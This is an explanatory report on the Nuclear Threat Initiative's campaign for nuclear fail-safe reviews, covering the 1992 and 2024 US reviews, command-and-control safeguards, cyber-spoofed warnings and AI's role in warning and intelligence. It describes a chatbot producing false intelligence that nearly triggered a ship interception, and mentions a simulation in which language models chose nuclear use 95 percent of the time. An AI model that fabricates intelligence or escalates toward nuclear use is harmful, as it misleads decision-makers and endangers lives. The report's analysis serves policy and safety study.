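# The Nuclear Threat Initiative's proposal for fail-safe reviews of nuclear weapons and their command systems

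## What is a nuclear fail-safe review, and where did the proposal come from?

A nuclear fail-safe review is a periodic examination of whether a state's safeguards against the unauthorized, accidental or mistaken use of its nuclear weapons still work. The reviewers have some independence from those who run the weapons. The United States finished one review in 1992 and another in 2024. In *Guarding the unthinkable*, a policy brief for the European Leadership Network, Berghofer (2025) found no public sign of a comprehensive review in any other nuclear-armed state.

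The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, wants all nine nuclear-armed states to hold fail-safe reviews and keep repeating them. Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator from Georgia until 1997, and Ernest Moniz, US energy secretary from 2013 to 2017, have led the campaign since 2020. They argue that cyber threats and new technologies have changed the risks around nuclear weapons, while many safeguards date from the Cold War.

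### From a warning to a launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, sensors, networks and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and transmit orders. In the United States, the process works roughly like this. A satellite detects the heat of a rocket engine, and some minutes later ground radars look for the missile itself. Officers at a warning center compare the readings and judge whether the attack is real. If they think it may be, they bring the president into an emergency conference, where commanders describe the attack and the possible responses. The president chooses a response and proves his or her identity with a code. The Pentagon then sends missile, submarine and bomber crews a short coded order, called an Emergency Action Message, which they check against their own codes before launching.

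A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Detection, assessment and transmission take up most of that time, leaving the president a few minutes of decision time. A leader has only those minutes to recognize a false warning, which is a report of an attack that is not happening, caused by a fault, a misreading or deliberate interference.

The system must ensure that nuclear weapons work promptly when the president orders their use and do not work in any other circumstances. Most measures that help with one of these requirements make the other harder to meet. For example, a lock that needs a code stops a rogue crew, but it also stops a loyal crew that has lost contact with headquarters.

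A rule that the US Air Force adopted in 1958 illustrates the conflict. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, a formerly top-secret paper to the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the US armed services), describes a "Fail Safe" procedure for nuclear bombers. Crews would take off on a warning and fly toward their targets, but turn for home at a set point unless they had received a "go" word. In tests, 95 percent of the aircraft received it.

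Suppose 100 bombers take off and radio trouble keeps about five from receiving orders. If the attack is real, those five never hear the order to continue, so they go home. Under the opposite rule, with crews continuing unless someone recalled them, about five bombers would fly on to the Soviet Union after a false alarm. The rule didn't make the radios more reliable, but it meant that a failed radio would turn a bomber back instead of letting it attack by mistake.

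The procedure also allowed a bolder posture. Because crews would turn back by default, the chief of staff had already ordered the whole alert force to launch automatically in a defense emergency, so that his bombers would not be caught on the ground. Two months later President Eisenhower's advisers discussed the procedure, by then renamed "Positive Control". Eisenhower had asked whether bombers could circle at the turn-back point, which would have given Washington longer to decide. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 367th Meeting of the National Security Council*, the Joint Chiefs liked the idea but could offer it for only a small part of the force, because the war plan already used nearly all the fuel to reach as many targets as possible.

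Modern safeguards mostly work closer to the weapon. Examples in NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* include permissive action links, which are coded devices that someone must unlock before a weapon can fire, and the two-person rule, under which no one person has the practical ability to launch or detonate a weapon. The two-person rule applies to crews and custodians, but in most nuclear-armed states, including the United States and Russia, one leader can still decide on a launch (Moniz and Nunn, 2021, *Biden should do more to prevent the accidental launch of nuclear weapons*).

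### The Kirkpatrick review

In 1990 Nunn, then chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, urged the George H. W. Bush administration to have an independent group examine these safeguards. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney chartered a federal advisory committee and chose Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, to lead it. Berghofer writes that Congress mandated the review, but NTI's fact sheet *Failsafe Review* and Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, describe a decision by the administration with Nunn's backing. Since Cheney issued the charter, Congress seems to have pressed for the review rather than required it by law.

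The committee's final report, known as the FARR, is only partly public. The OSD/JS FOIA Library's *Nuclear, Chemical and Biological Matters*, a Pentagon list of documents released under freedom-of-information law, includes the report with large portions redacted. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* is the fullest guide to the unredacted text.

Cheney first asked the committee whether the command system could guarantee both that nobody would use a weapon without authority and that an authorized order would take effect in time. He also asked it to look for weaknesses in the system, and to judge whether the United States should put coded control devices on its nuclear weapons at sea and post-launch destruct devices on all its nuclear weapons. Finally, he wanted measures to prevent war from starting through accident, misinterpretation, miscalculation, terrorism,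 a technological surprise or a deliberate act.

Three working groups, on security, technology and risk reduction, assisted Kirkpatrick. Five study groups contributed more detailed work on policy and requirements, weapon systems, the command and control system, remote destruction, and control devices. To stay somewhat independent of the Pentagon, the committee heard briefings from authorities outside government and considered dissent from the study groups' results. It also used red teaming, in which people play the adversary and try to defeat a system or an argument.

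The technology group studied cryptographically coded electronic locks for every nuclear weapon system at sea. Submarines were a difficult case because a submerged boat is hard to reach by radio. A lock that opens only with a code from outside adds a real chance that the crew will be unable to carry out a valid launch order. Without the lock, procedure and discipline must prevent an unauthorized launch.

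In 1958, the Air Force chief wrote that missiles, unlike bombers, "could not be turned back" after a false alarm. Post-launch destruction would address that problem. A study group looked at devices for land-based, submarine-launched and cruise missiles, and later for short-range missiles and bombs. It came up with five options, which NTI's summary names but doesn't explain: passive, active enable, active destruct, bi-national and open source. Judging by the names, some weapons would need a further signal to stay live, a signal would destroy others, and in one version the other side might share control. The obvious risk is that an enemy who obtained or imitated the destruct signal could disarm a retaliatory strike in flight.

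Beyond hardware, the committee recommended stricter reliability standards for personnel, agreements to consult other countries after a nuclear weapons incident, and the transfer of selected safety technology to other states case by case. It also suggested cooperating with Russia on early warning of launches and a shared lexicon of command terms, and holding talks on deactivating some forces early. These recommendations partly reflected the committee's view that the danger of a massive surprise attack had almost vanished and that the main worry was proliferation as the Soviet bloc broke up.

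It is unclear how much of this the government carried out. Andreasen, who directed defense policy and arms control on the National Security Council staff from 1993 to 2001, writes that the commission "authorized more than 50 steps" against unauthorized, accidental or mistaken use. "Authorized" is an odd word here, because an advisory committee can recommend steps but cannot order them. NTI's summary lists only about a dozen risk-reduction measures and device options. The figure of 50 may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it because most of the findings and recommendations are still secret.

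NTI found strong public evidence that one measure was implemented, the coded devices on ballistic missile submarines. The Pentagon's 1994 Nuclear Posture Review and its 1995 annual statement to Congress both refer to plans for them, and secondary sources put completion in 1996 or 1997. There is very little public evidence of action on post-launch destruction or the wider command system, apart from at least one public statement that the Pentagon had moved to clarify its Emergency Action Message procedures. At least four of the risk-reduction ideas also appear in a Pentagon paper from November 1991, when the committee was still at work. NTI could not tell whether the committee had influenced the Pentagon or the reverse, or whether the ideas were just common sense.

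This is much more modest than NTI's fact sheet, in which NTI credited the review with important opportunities "that were later implemented". The coded locks are still a serious result because they changed what a submarine crew could physically do. But the campaign relies on the review as its precedent, and only one hardware change from it has been publicly confirmed, while a large part of the review remains classified.

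The fact sheet also states that nobody held a similar review in the following three decades. That seems fair if "similar" means a review of the safeguards as a whole, though outsiders did examine the nuclear forces during that time. For the *Independent Review of the Department of Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2014), a team reporting to Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel visited all the Navy and Air Force nuclear forces in the United States. Hagel had asked how to improve the way the mission was carried out, not how a weapon might go off by mistake.

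### How the campaign began

Nunn and Moniz described the danger before they proposed fail-safe reviews. *The Return of Doomsday* (Moniz and Nunn, 2019) opens with an imagined crisis over Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Russian forces shoot down a NATO observer aircraft, NATO sends warplanes and ships to the area, and both sides warn that they might use nuclear weapons. Then a cyberattack of unknown origin inserts a fake NATO air attack into Russia's early-warning system. With minutes to decide and no working crisis channel to NATO, Russia fires conventional missiles, and the exchange escalates to nuclear use.

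The essay does not propose a fail-safe review, though one would seem to follow naturally from that story. It calls for Washington and Moscow to resume talks, including between nuclear commanders, and to extend New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic weapons. It also calls for more decision time and agreed limits on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems, and questions whether US and Russian nuclear weapons deployed forward in Europe are worth the risk. Nearly all of this depended on Russian cooperation.

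In *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), which works with NTI on the campaign, dates the first proposal to a speech Nunn gave in March 2020 for the 50th anniversary of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He spoke on March 5 at a conference at the United Nations in New York (Ford, 2020, *Opening Remarks in Celebration of the 50th Anniversary of the NPT*). Near the end of a long list of suggestions, Nunn called on all nuclear weapons states to review their own weapons, command and warning systems to reduce the risk of war through "accident, miscalculation, nuclear terrorism or cyber-attack". Apart from the mention of cyberattack, this is close to the wording of Cheney's mandate. Nunn also wanted every such state to be able to destroy its own missiles after a mistaken launch, as operators can with satellite launches. This was the least documented of the Kirkpatrick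 options, and it was part of the proposal from the start. The proposal did not yet include independent reviewers.

After the election that November, Moniz and Nunn (2020) suggested in *Sleepwalking Toward the Nuclear Precipice* that President-elect Joe Biden order a review of US command, control and warning systems and encourage other states to do the same. The review was one of many recommendations, behind the extension of New START. By November 2021, Moniz and Nunn had devoted a *Washington Post* opinion piece to it, which cited Kirkpatrick's committee as the precedent and again raised post-launch destruction. Congress passed a law requiring a review in December 2021.

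In April 2023, with an American review under way, the pair published another essay in *Foreign Affairs*, "Confronting the New Nuclear Peril". According to NTI's summary, they argued that the dangers that had led the United States to act "almost certainly exist in other capitals". They called the verifiable elimination of nuclear weapons the ultimate fail-safe measure. They conceded that the war in Ukraine and other tensions might make it unrealistic for now, but asked governments not to wait for more peaceful times.

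### The terms of the proposal

NTI described its design for a review most fully in a fact sheet about the American one. It wanted the review to be independent and conducted at an appropriate level of classification, with substantial input from scientists, private companies and government experts. Reviewers would be free to make technical, procedural, capital and policy recommendations, covering steps the United States could take alone and steps it could pursue with other countries. NTI also wanted the president to set the direction and Congress to oversee the work and support its main results.

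Reviewers with classified access are rarely fully independent, since the people who know these systems well enough to find their faults have usually worked on them. Berghofer describes the reviewers in both American cases as "semi-independent", meaning they could see secret material but did not belong to the nuclear establishment. A government will probably not tolerate more independence than that in a review of its nuclear weapons.

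The review should also be repeated, though nobody has set an interval. The 2021 article gave a maximum of two years between certifications of nuclear systems and fail-safe procedures, but certification is a narrower exercise than a full review. APLN describes the reviews as unilateral steps that need no negotiation, treaty or verification, and the terms do not require a state to publish or share its findings.

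The Nuclear Threat Initiative thinks the idea can survive while arms control stalls, mainly because a country gains from guarding against its own accidents whatever its rivals do. No government wants its weapons to go off by mistake, and its rivals also benefit from the safeguard. In a treaty, each side gives up something it values on condition that the other does too, and each needs a way to catch cheating. A safeguard against accidents involves no such trade, so neither side has a reason to cheat.

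The argument is good, but the two demands on NC3 limit how far it applies. A state should adopt any safeguard that doesn't reduce reliability, whether or not others ask it to. But when a safeguard does reduce reliability, as with a destruct device that an enemy might trigger, the state that installs it takes on a weakness its rivals don't share, so it again has a reason to wait for them to act. A state also only partly controls its decision time, which depends on how fast and how close the other side's missiles are. Moniz and Nunn seem to have recognized these limits in a 2020 essay, when they hoped an American review would prepare "reciprocal changes in Russia". The essay also proposed rules against cyberattacks on nuclear systems, and their 2021 article added a joint center for sharing early-warning data, neither of which a country can set up alone.

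### How far does "fail-safe" reach?

Supporters of fail-safe reviews do not all mean the same thing by the term. The examples on NTI's page are locks, switches and the two-person rule. Andreasen's much longer list of possible fail-safe measures includes a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, changes to the triad (the US mix of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers), and limits on the president's sole authority to order nuclear use. Moniz and Nunn also favored such limits in 2020, calling them perhaps the most consequential change Biden could make, but they proposed them as a separate step from the review. They wanted a presidential directive requiring consultation, where time allowed, with senior officials and with congressional leaders of both parties.

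The broad scope of a fail-safe review is partly due to the definition of fail-safe, which covers mistaken use. The mistake these authors fear most is a leader ordering a launch because of a false warning. In that case the order is authentic, the codes match, the crews obey, and the locks and weapons work as designed, so a review confined to hardware and crew procedures would find nothing wrong. To address mistaken use, a review also has to examine how the warning reaches the leader and how the leader decides, which leads to questions about doctrine and sole authority.

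The difference matters to a government deciding whether to accept a review. A defense ministry that would welcome an inspection of locks and message procedures, which leaves nuclear policy alone, could easily refuse to let semi-independent outsiders judge policy questions such as whether the country should ever strike first or whether its president should have sole authority to order a launch.

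## How could cyberattack or AI lead to mistaken nuclear use?

False warnings have occurred without cyberattacks or AI. In 1980 a faulty computer chip at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missiles, produced a warning of missiles heading for the United States. In 1983 a Soviet system registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as five incoming missiles. Both times, people worked out that the warning was false before anyone ordered a launch.

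*Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer 2018), NTI's main study of the subject, argues that an attacker could deliberately cause false warnings like those that a faulty chip and clouds caused by accident. NTI had brought together former officials, military leaders and technical experts in 2016, and the group analyzed four scenarios that it considered plausible. When the study came out, nobody had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system, so its argument relies on past accidents, attacks on other kinds of computer system, and expert judgment.

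### False warnings, broken links and shared systems

In the study's false-warning scenario, someone interferes with the early-warning sensors, or with the computers that carry their data, at a time of high tension with Russia. Screens at NORAD show many incoming missiles, and officers alert the White House. The president and aides know the warning may be fake, but they have only minutes and cannot find out. If they wait and the attack is real, they could lose a large part of the US nuclear force, especially the land-based missiles, which must launch quickly to survive. The president might therefore launch first in response to a false warning.

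Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think a third party or non-state group is the most plausible source of a faked attack warning. That makes sense, because a state that faked an attack by its own forces would invite a real one in return. They expect a hostile state to blind the warning system instead, to hide a real attack.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how exposed the American system is. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that the United States could not be confident its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated opponent. The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review acknowledged the cyber threat but called NC3 "assured and effective". Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer reply that such an assurance can hold only for the moment it is given.

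In a second scenario, Russian commanders receive an unlikely warning of incoming missiles and cannot reach their American counterparts because the lines are down. They know that hackers have recently tried to enter their systems, so they cannot tell whether the warning is real. A loss of contact between leaders and their own forces could be just as dangerous, because the leaders might doubt that a later launch order would get through. In 2010, an equipment failure cut the Air Force's contact with 50 nuclear missiles in Wyoming for about 45 minutes, but it happened in peacetime and had no further consequences.

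Leaders could also lose confidence in the weapons themselves. If technicians found hostile code in a missile component during a crisis, nobody would know how far it had spread or what the adversary planned to do next, and leaders might feel pressure to use the weapons while they still worked. The study describes this use-or-lose outcome as the most extreme and least likely version of the scenario. It adds that a credible claim to have planted such code could do as much harm as the code itself. The study's remaining scenario, in which attackers disable a base's security and steal a weapon, concerns unauthorized rather than mistaken use.

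Some satellites and networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Armies have often attacked an enemy's communications early in a conventional war. If those systems also carry nuclear orders or missile warnings, the other side may take the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike and respond as if it were. States could promise not to attack such systems, but Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer consider that promise nearly impossible to verify. Separating nuclear networks from conventional ones would take sustained work to find every hidden connection.

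Attacks on the weapons can cause the same confusion. In June 2025 Ukraine hit five Russian air bases with drones launched from trucks, reportedly striking nuclear-capable bombers. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, treat the raid as a sign that the line between conventional and nuclear war is blurring. The raid is good evidence that conventional weapons can reach nuclear forces, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so it is weaker evidence that such attacks lead to nuclear escalation.

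### Where AI enters the chain

Publicly known uses of AI in nuclear systems are modest. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, although they mention progress on AI for NC3 cybersecurity. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes two projects more directly related to missile warning. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, has announced plans for a tool that would combine satellite, radar and other data and identify connections that analysts might miss. Both projects could affect what officers see when they judge whether an attack is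 real, though neither would have AI choose a response.

The best public example of a dangerous AI error comes from conventional operations. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the error for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, and the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into a standard intelligence report, a format that military officials trust.

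Lillis and Cohen's sources said that planes were in the air and an armed team was preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the report and found the mistake. One source said it "almost started a war". The account relies on unnamed sources, four of whom were familiar with the episode, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The episode did not involve nuclear command, and officials caught the error. But they had time to check the underlying intelligence, which a president facing a missile warning might not have.

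Another case from the same war is less clear. Agahi attributes the US strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, to reliance on AI-generated assessments without adequate checks. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that the investigators' two main findings were a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that did not exchange data. The military did use AI to select targets in that war, but these findings do not establish that an AI error caused the strike.

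The Chinese ship report also illustrates how people can trust a machine's output too much. For their NTI report, Shaw and colleagues interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology. One worried that a language model could instantly produce a briefing so detailed and polished that a president would assume experienced staff had already checked it. Several feared that an adversary could use fake recordings, corrupted data or cyberattacks to shape what the president believed, leading to "good decisions based on bad information". Individual experts raised these possibilities, and Shaw and colleagues say the report is not a consensus. Psychologists call the general tendency to trust machines too much "automation bias". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI center, expects the most advanced models to make it worse (Shanahan (2026), in *Remarks on Mitigating the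 Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*).

Less decision time makes any of these errors harder to catch. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the US could have less than 20 minutes to decide how to respond after detecting a launch. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), boost-glide weapons such as Russia's Avangard could cut this to less than 10 minutes because they use AI-enabled guidance to maneuver around sensors and defenses. No leader has yet had to respond to such an attack, so its effect on a real decision is conjecture.

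### How much is an alarm worth?

A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how much damage a small change in a warning system can do.

Suppose a sensor that repeatedly checks for an attack detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 100,000 checks when there is no attack. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack at any one check is 1 in 10,000. Ten million such checks are far more than a crisis would allow, but they make the proportions easy to see. They would include 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. The checks with no attack would produce about 100 false alarms. So 990 of roughly 1,090 alarms, or about 91 percent, would be real.

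If interference or a model error raises the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000, the sensor still detects 990 attacks but also gives about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of alarms are real. The screen may look the same, and operators who do not know about the change may still believe that 91 percent are real.

Leaders' estimate of the chance that an alarm is real depends as much on how likely an attack seemed beforehand as on the sensor's reliability. If a false intelligence report persuades them that the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, the alarm will raise their estimate to 91 percent, even if they know that the sensor has become less reliable. An AI error in an intelligence office could therefore make a false warning more convincing without affecting the warning system.

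The usual protection is a second sensor, as when US ground radars check a satellite's report. Suppose both sensors have the worse false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both will give a false alarm in only one check in a million, and a double alarm will be right about 99 percent of the time. But if both feeds pass through the same AI model, one mistake in the model can produce both alarms.

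| Share of each sensor's false alarms that come from the shared model | Chance that an attack is real when both sensors report one |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| One in ten | 49% |
| Half | 16% |
| All | 9% |

Even a small shared error removes most of the benefit of a second sensor, and when the model causes all the false alarms, the second sensor adds nothing. Shaw and colleagues suggest a "multi-model rule", under which several distinct AI models would vote on a warning. This would help to the extent that the models make different mistakes. That could be difficult, because nobody has data from a real large-scale nuclear attack and developers would have to train the models partly on simulated ones. Models trained on the same simulations may well make the same mistakes.

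### Is human control enough?

The usual political response to these risks is a human control pledge, a promise that humans, not AI, will decide on nuclear use. The United States, China and Britain have each made some form of this pledge. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (NTI, September 2026), Isabelle Williams, a senior director at NTI and a co-author of its 2025 report, considers such pledges important but insufficient.

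Her argument starts well before the launch decision. Governments are beginning to use AI for intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. These uses can influence how leaders detect a threat, interpret a warning, assess an adversary's intentions and compare their options. If AI also speeds up events until people need it to keep pace, Williams finds it unclear what meaningful human control would mean. In the example above, a president who believes the 91 percent figure can freely and carefully decide to launch, and the government would have kept its pledge even though there was probably no attack.

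Shanahan similarly thinks the most consequential risks may come from AI changing what commanders believe and how fast they must act, rather than from AI having authority over weapons. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that today's AI systems are already capable enough to cause a nuclear war.

AI Frontiers' article makes the opposing case, and much of it is persuasive. Political leaders are confident in their own judgment, so they are very unlikely to let a machine make the most important decision of their lives or to follow its advice against their own views. An elected leader who proposed handing over the decision would face a public outcry. Authoritarian leaders have even less reason to share power, and China reserves nuclear launch authority for the chairman of its Central Military Commission. On this view, pledges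 are easy to make because they rule out something no leader would have considered.

Militaries also have little use for AI in nuclear decisions. They want it for conventional war, where they must find and strike thousands of moving targets, whereas nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which were for AI in nuclear decisions. If that is right, then experiments such as a King's College London simulation, in which language models turned to nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time, are weak evidence of how a real war might start.

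AI might also make mistaken use less likely. Agahi suggests that it could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and recognize when a faulty sensor has caused a warning. Recognizing a faulty sensor might have helped with a failure like the one in 1980. Faster analysis could leave a leader more time to think. In the example above, an AI system that reduced false alarms from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million would raise the chance that an alarm is real from 91 to 99 percent. Shaw and colleagues also list better warning among the main opportunities. NTI described AI in nuclear-weapon systems as "neither all good nor all bad" when it introduced an earlier paper.

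These arguments work well against the fear that a government will let a machine launch nuclear weapons, but less well against Williams's concern. A confident leader may reject a machine's advice and still rely on intelligence that a machine has selected, summarized or got wrong. AI Frontiers largely agrees, warning that fakes, model errors and shorter decision times could lead humans to start a nuclear war. It differs mainly on the remedy, prioritizing limits on hypersonic weapons over measures to keep AI away from nuclear launch.

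It is still unclear whether AI will raise or lower the overall risk. The improvements in warning are mostly proposals or development projects, and no public test shows how they perform under attack. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that a system trained on other kinds of crisis is more likely to miss or misread signals in a nuclear one. But no AI error is publicly known to have caused a false nuclear warning.

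### What would an "AI-informed" review test?

Williams wants governments to hold what she calls AI-informed fail-safe reviews. She thinks AI may have undermined three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can adequately test new technology. A review that questioned these assumptions would have to cover much more than locks and launch procedures.

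A fail-safe review would need to begin by finding out where AI is in use, including in conventional intelligence systems that feed into nuclear decisions. The chatbot in the Chinese ship case would not have appeared on any list of nuclear equipment. Reviewers would then have to trace each warning back to its origin and check whether sources that seem independent depend on the same model or training data. They would also need to test people, for example by giving experienced officers a convincing but false AI assessment in an exercise, with a realistic time limit, and seeing how many notice.

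The reliability of the machines is harder to measure. An article in War on the Rocks proposes borrowing from civil nuclear regulation and setting a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental launch. That would give reviewers a clear standard, and part of the probability is measurable. For instance, about 300,000 checks without a false alarm would give 95 percent confidence that the true rate of false alarms is below 1 in 100,000. But the result applies only to the conditions of the test. The rate could change after a software update, or if an adversary deliberately creates conditions the system has never encountered. Nobody can measure from experience how well the system would detect a large nuclear attack, because there has never been one.

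The reviewers would also need to understand both nuclear operations and advanced AI. Williams observes that developers of the most advanced models usually know little about how nuclear forces operate, and that many of the people who run those forces or set policy for them understand advanced AI poorly. Private companies develop most advanced AI, so a government might have to give some of their engineers access to its nuclear secrets, or ask the companies to open their models to its reviewers.

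## What did the second US review examine, and what came of it?

Congress ordered the second US review in Section 1644 of its *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022* (2021), which became law on December 27, 2021. Berghofer quotes the lawmakers' reason, which was that new threats had arisen in "the cyber, space, and information warfare domains" since the Kirkpatrick review. AI was not on that list. The reviewers may still have looked at it, because AI systems are open to cyberattack and can produce false information, but the quoted wording did not require them to.

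### What Congress asked for

Section 1644, as quoted by Andreasen, required the defense secretary to arrange an independent review of the "safety, security, and reliability of covered nuclear systems", conducted in a similar manner to Kirkpatrick's. The Biden administration promised to commission the independent review in its Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, on October 27, 2022. It listed the systems to be covered as US nuclear weapons, NC3, and "integrated tactical warning/attack assessment systems", the sensors and computers that officers use to detect an attack and judge whether it is real.

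The review's scope included warning systems, and therefore false warnings, though "safety, security, and reliability" could still be read as covering only equipment. But Congress modeled the new review on Kirkpatrick's, whose mandate also included misinterpretation and miscalculation. That gave the new reviewers good grounds to study how leaders reach a decision, though it is not publicly known whether they did.

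The law's requirement for independence is also open to interpretation. NTI's fact sheet *The Fail-Safe Review* states that the law requires the secretary to charter a federal advisory committee, but the sentences that Andreasen quotes require only a review "in a manner similar to" the one such a committee did in 1990–1992. The difference affects what outsiders can learn, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires an advisory committee to file a charter and have a balanced membership, even if it meets in secret. A contractor or an informal panel would not have to do either.

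Section 1644 mainly added independence, because officials were already assessing their own systems. Section 492 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the officials responsible for nuclear delivery systems and for nuclear command and control to assess them in every even-numbered year. The first three qualities they must judge are safety, security and reliability, which Section 1644 also names. They report to the defense secretary and the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Pentagon and the Energy Department, by December 1. An independent reviewer has less reason to hold back than an official who has spent years building a system and may be slow to report a serious flaw in it.

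NTI published its own design for the review in October 2022, the same month the administration promised the review, and hoped for "broad-ranging, innovative, and actionable" recommendations.

### A finished review without public findings

The second review covered all US nuclear systems, according to NTI, and ended in 2024. That September, Andreasen expected the results in the fall. Berghofer writes that the reviewers finished shortly before the Trump administration took office in January 2025.

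Neither NTI nor Berghofer names the people who carried out the 2022–2024 review. Berghofer describes them only as semi-independent third parties with access to classified information. That leaves out who chose the reviewers, where they had worked and whether any of them understood modern AI, which are important details for a review distinguished by its independence. NTI's collection on fail-safe reviews offers the redacted Kirkpatrick report and the text of Section 1644 for download, but nothing from the 2022–2024 review.

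NTI says the review "was concluded in 2024 and briefed to Congress", but Berghofer wrote in October 2025 that "it can be assumed that Congress has not yet been briefed". The two are partners in the same campaign and receive money from the same foundation, so neither has an obvious motive to contradict the other.

NTI is more likely to be right. It worked with Congress on the law and states the briefing as a fact, while Berghofer offers an assumption, perhaps based on the lack of any announcement. Both could also have been right when they wrote. NTI's account is undated but lists publications from 2025, so the briefing may have come after Berghofer's paper. Or it may have been a closed session that she hadn't heard about, since Congress also received the Kirkpatrick results in a classified setting.

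Even if NTI is right, "briefed" could mean anything from an hour with a few staff members to a full report for the armed services committees. NTI doesn't say when the briefing took place, who gave it or who received it.

Andreasen argued that the next president should make sure the review's recommendations took effect, consider further steps and make fail-safe reviews a regular process. By October 2025, the Trump administration had made no public statement about the review or plans to act on its findings, according to Berghofer.

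This silence is only weak evidence that nothing happened. The Pentagon first mentioned its plans for coded submarine locks two years after the Kirkpatrick review ended, and the locks took another two or three years to finish. On the same timetable, the first public sign of a hardware change from the second review would appear around the end of 2026, and the hardware would be ready in 2028 or 2029. Changes to procedures could come much sooner, but outsiders would be less likely to notice them.

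A recent cybersecurity program resembles something the reviewers might have recommended, but it is poor evidence that the review had an effect. In April 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains US warheads, published a short guide to its "Comprehensive Cyber Assurance Strategy". NNSA (2026) describes a coordinated effort to find, assess and reduce cyber risks in operational technology, which usually means the computers that control physical equipment, and in the information technology of the weapons themselves. The agency presents the strategy as part of its own work against sabotage, known as countersubversion, and a government worried about hackers would probably have wanted such a program even without a fail-safe review.

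### What Congress has enacted on AI

On December 23, 2024, around the time the review ended, a new defense act (Public Law 118-159) set a policy on AI and nuclear weapons. Section 1638(b) states that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists three ways AI could do so: by affecting how weapons systems function, by affecting how crews check that a message really comes from their commanders, or by weakening the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use.

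All three examples concern the later part of the chain, from the president's decision to the weapon. The policy would count against an AI system that accepted a forged launch order or fired a missile without a human action. It does not mention early warning or intelligence, where an AI error could lead a president to give a genuine order. The examples suggest that "nuclear safeguards" does not cover warning systems, though a lawyer might argue that it does. Section 1638(b) therefore has the same gap that Williams sees in human control pledges.

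It is also a weak rule, because "should not" states a preference and the subsection contains no test, deadline or requirement to report to Congress. Lawmakers were much stricter about Chinese telecommunications equipment in December 2017. Section 1656 of that year's defense act, Public Law 115-91, gave the defense secretary 180 days to certify whether the nuclear mission, including NC3 and warning systems, depended on equipment or services from suppliers such as Huawei and ZTE. Starting a year after the act became law, the section barred the Pentagon from buying systems that depended on such equipment or services. The secretary could waive the ban case by case for one year, but only after certifying that protections were in place and that the equipment was being removed.

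Neither kind of law does the work of a fail-safe review. A rule addresses a danger that lawmakers already know about, such as a suspect supplier, while reviewers are supposed to find dangers that nobody has listed. The US measures differ like this:

| Measure | What it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1644 (2021) | Nuclear weapons, NC3 and warning systems | An independent review |
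| Section 492 of Title 10 | Delivery systems, and nuclear command and control | Assessments in even-numbered years by the officials in charge |
| Section 499 of Title 10 | Cyber resilience of nuclear command and control | A yearly assessment |
| Section 1656 (2017) | Telecommunications equipment and services from certain Chinese suppliers | A certification, then a ban with limited waivers |
| Section 1638(b) (2024) | AI and nuclear safeguards | Nothing specific; it states a policy |

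If the reviewers had traced where AI affects a warning, Congress could have written a rule for those places. The findings are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether lawmakers used them to write the AI policy in Section 1638(b) or wrote it independently.

### Can a secret review change anything?

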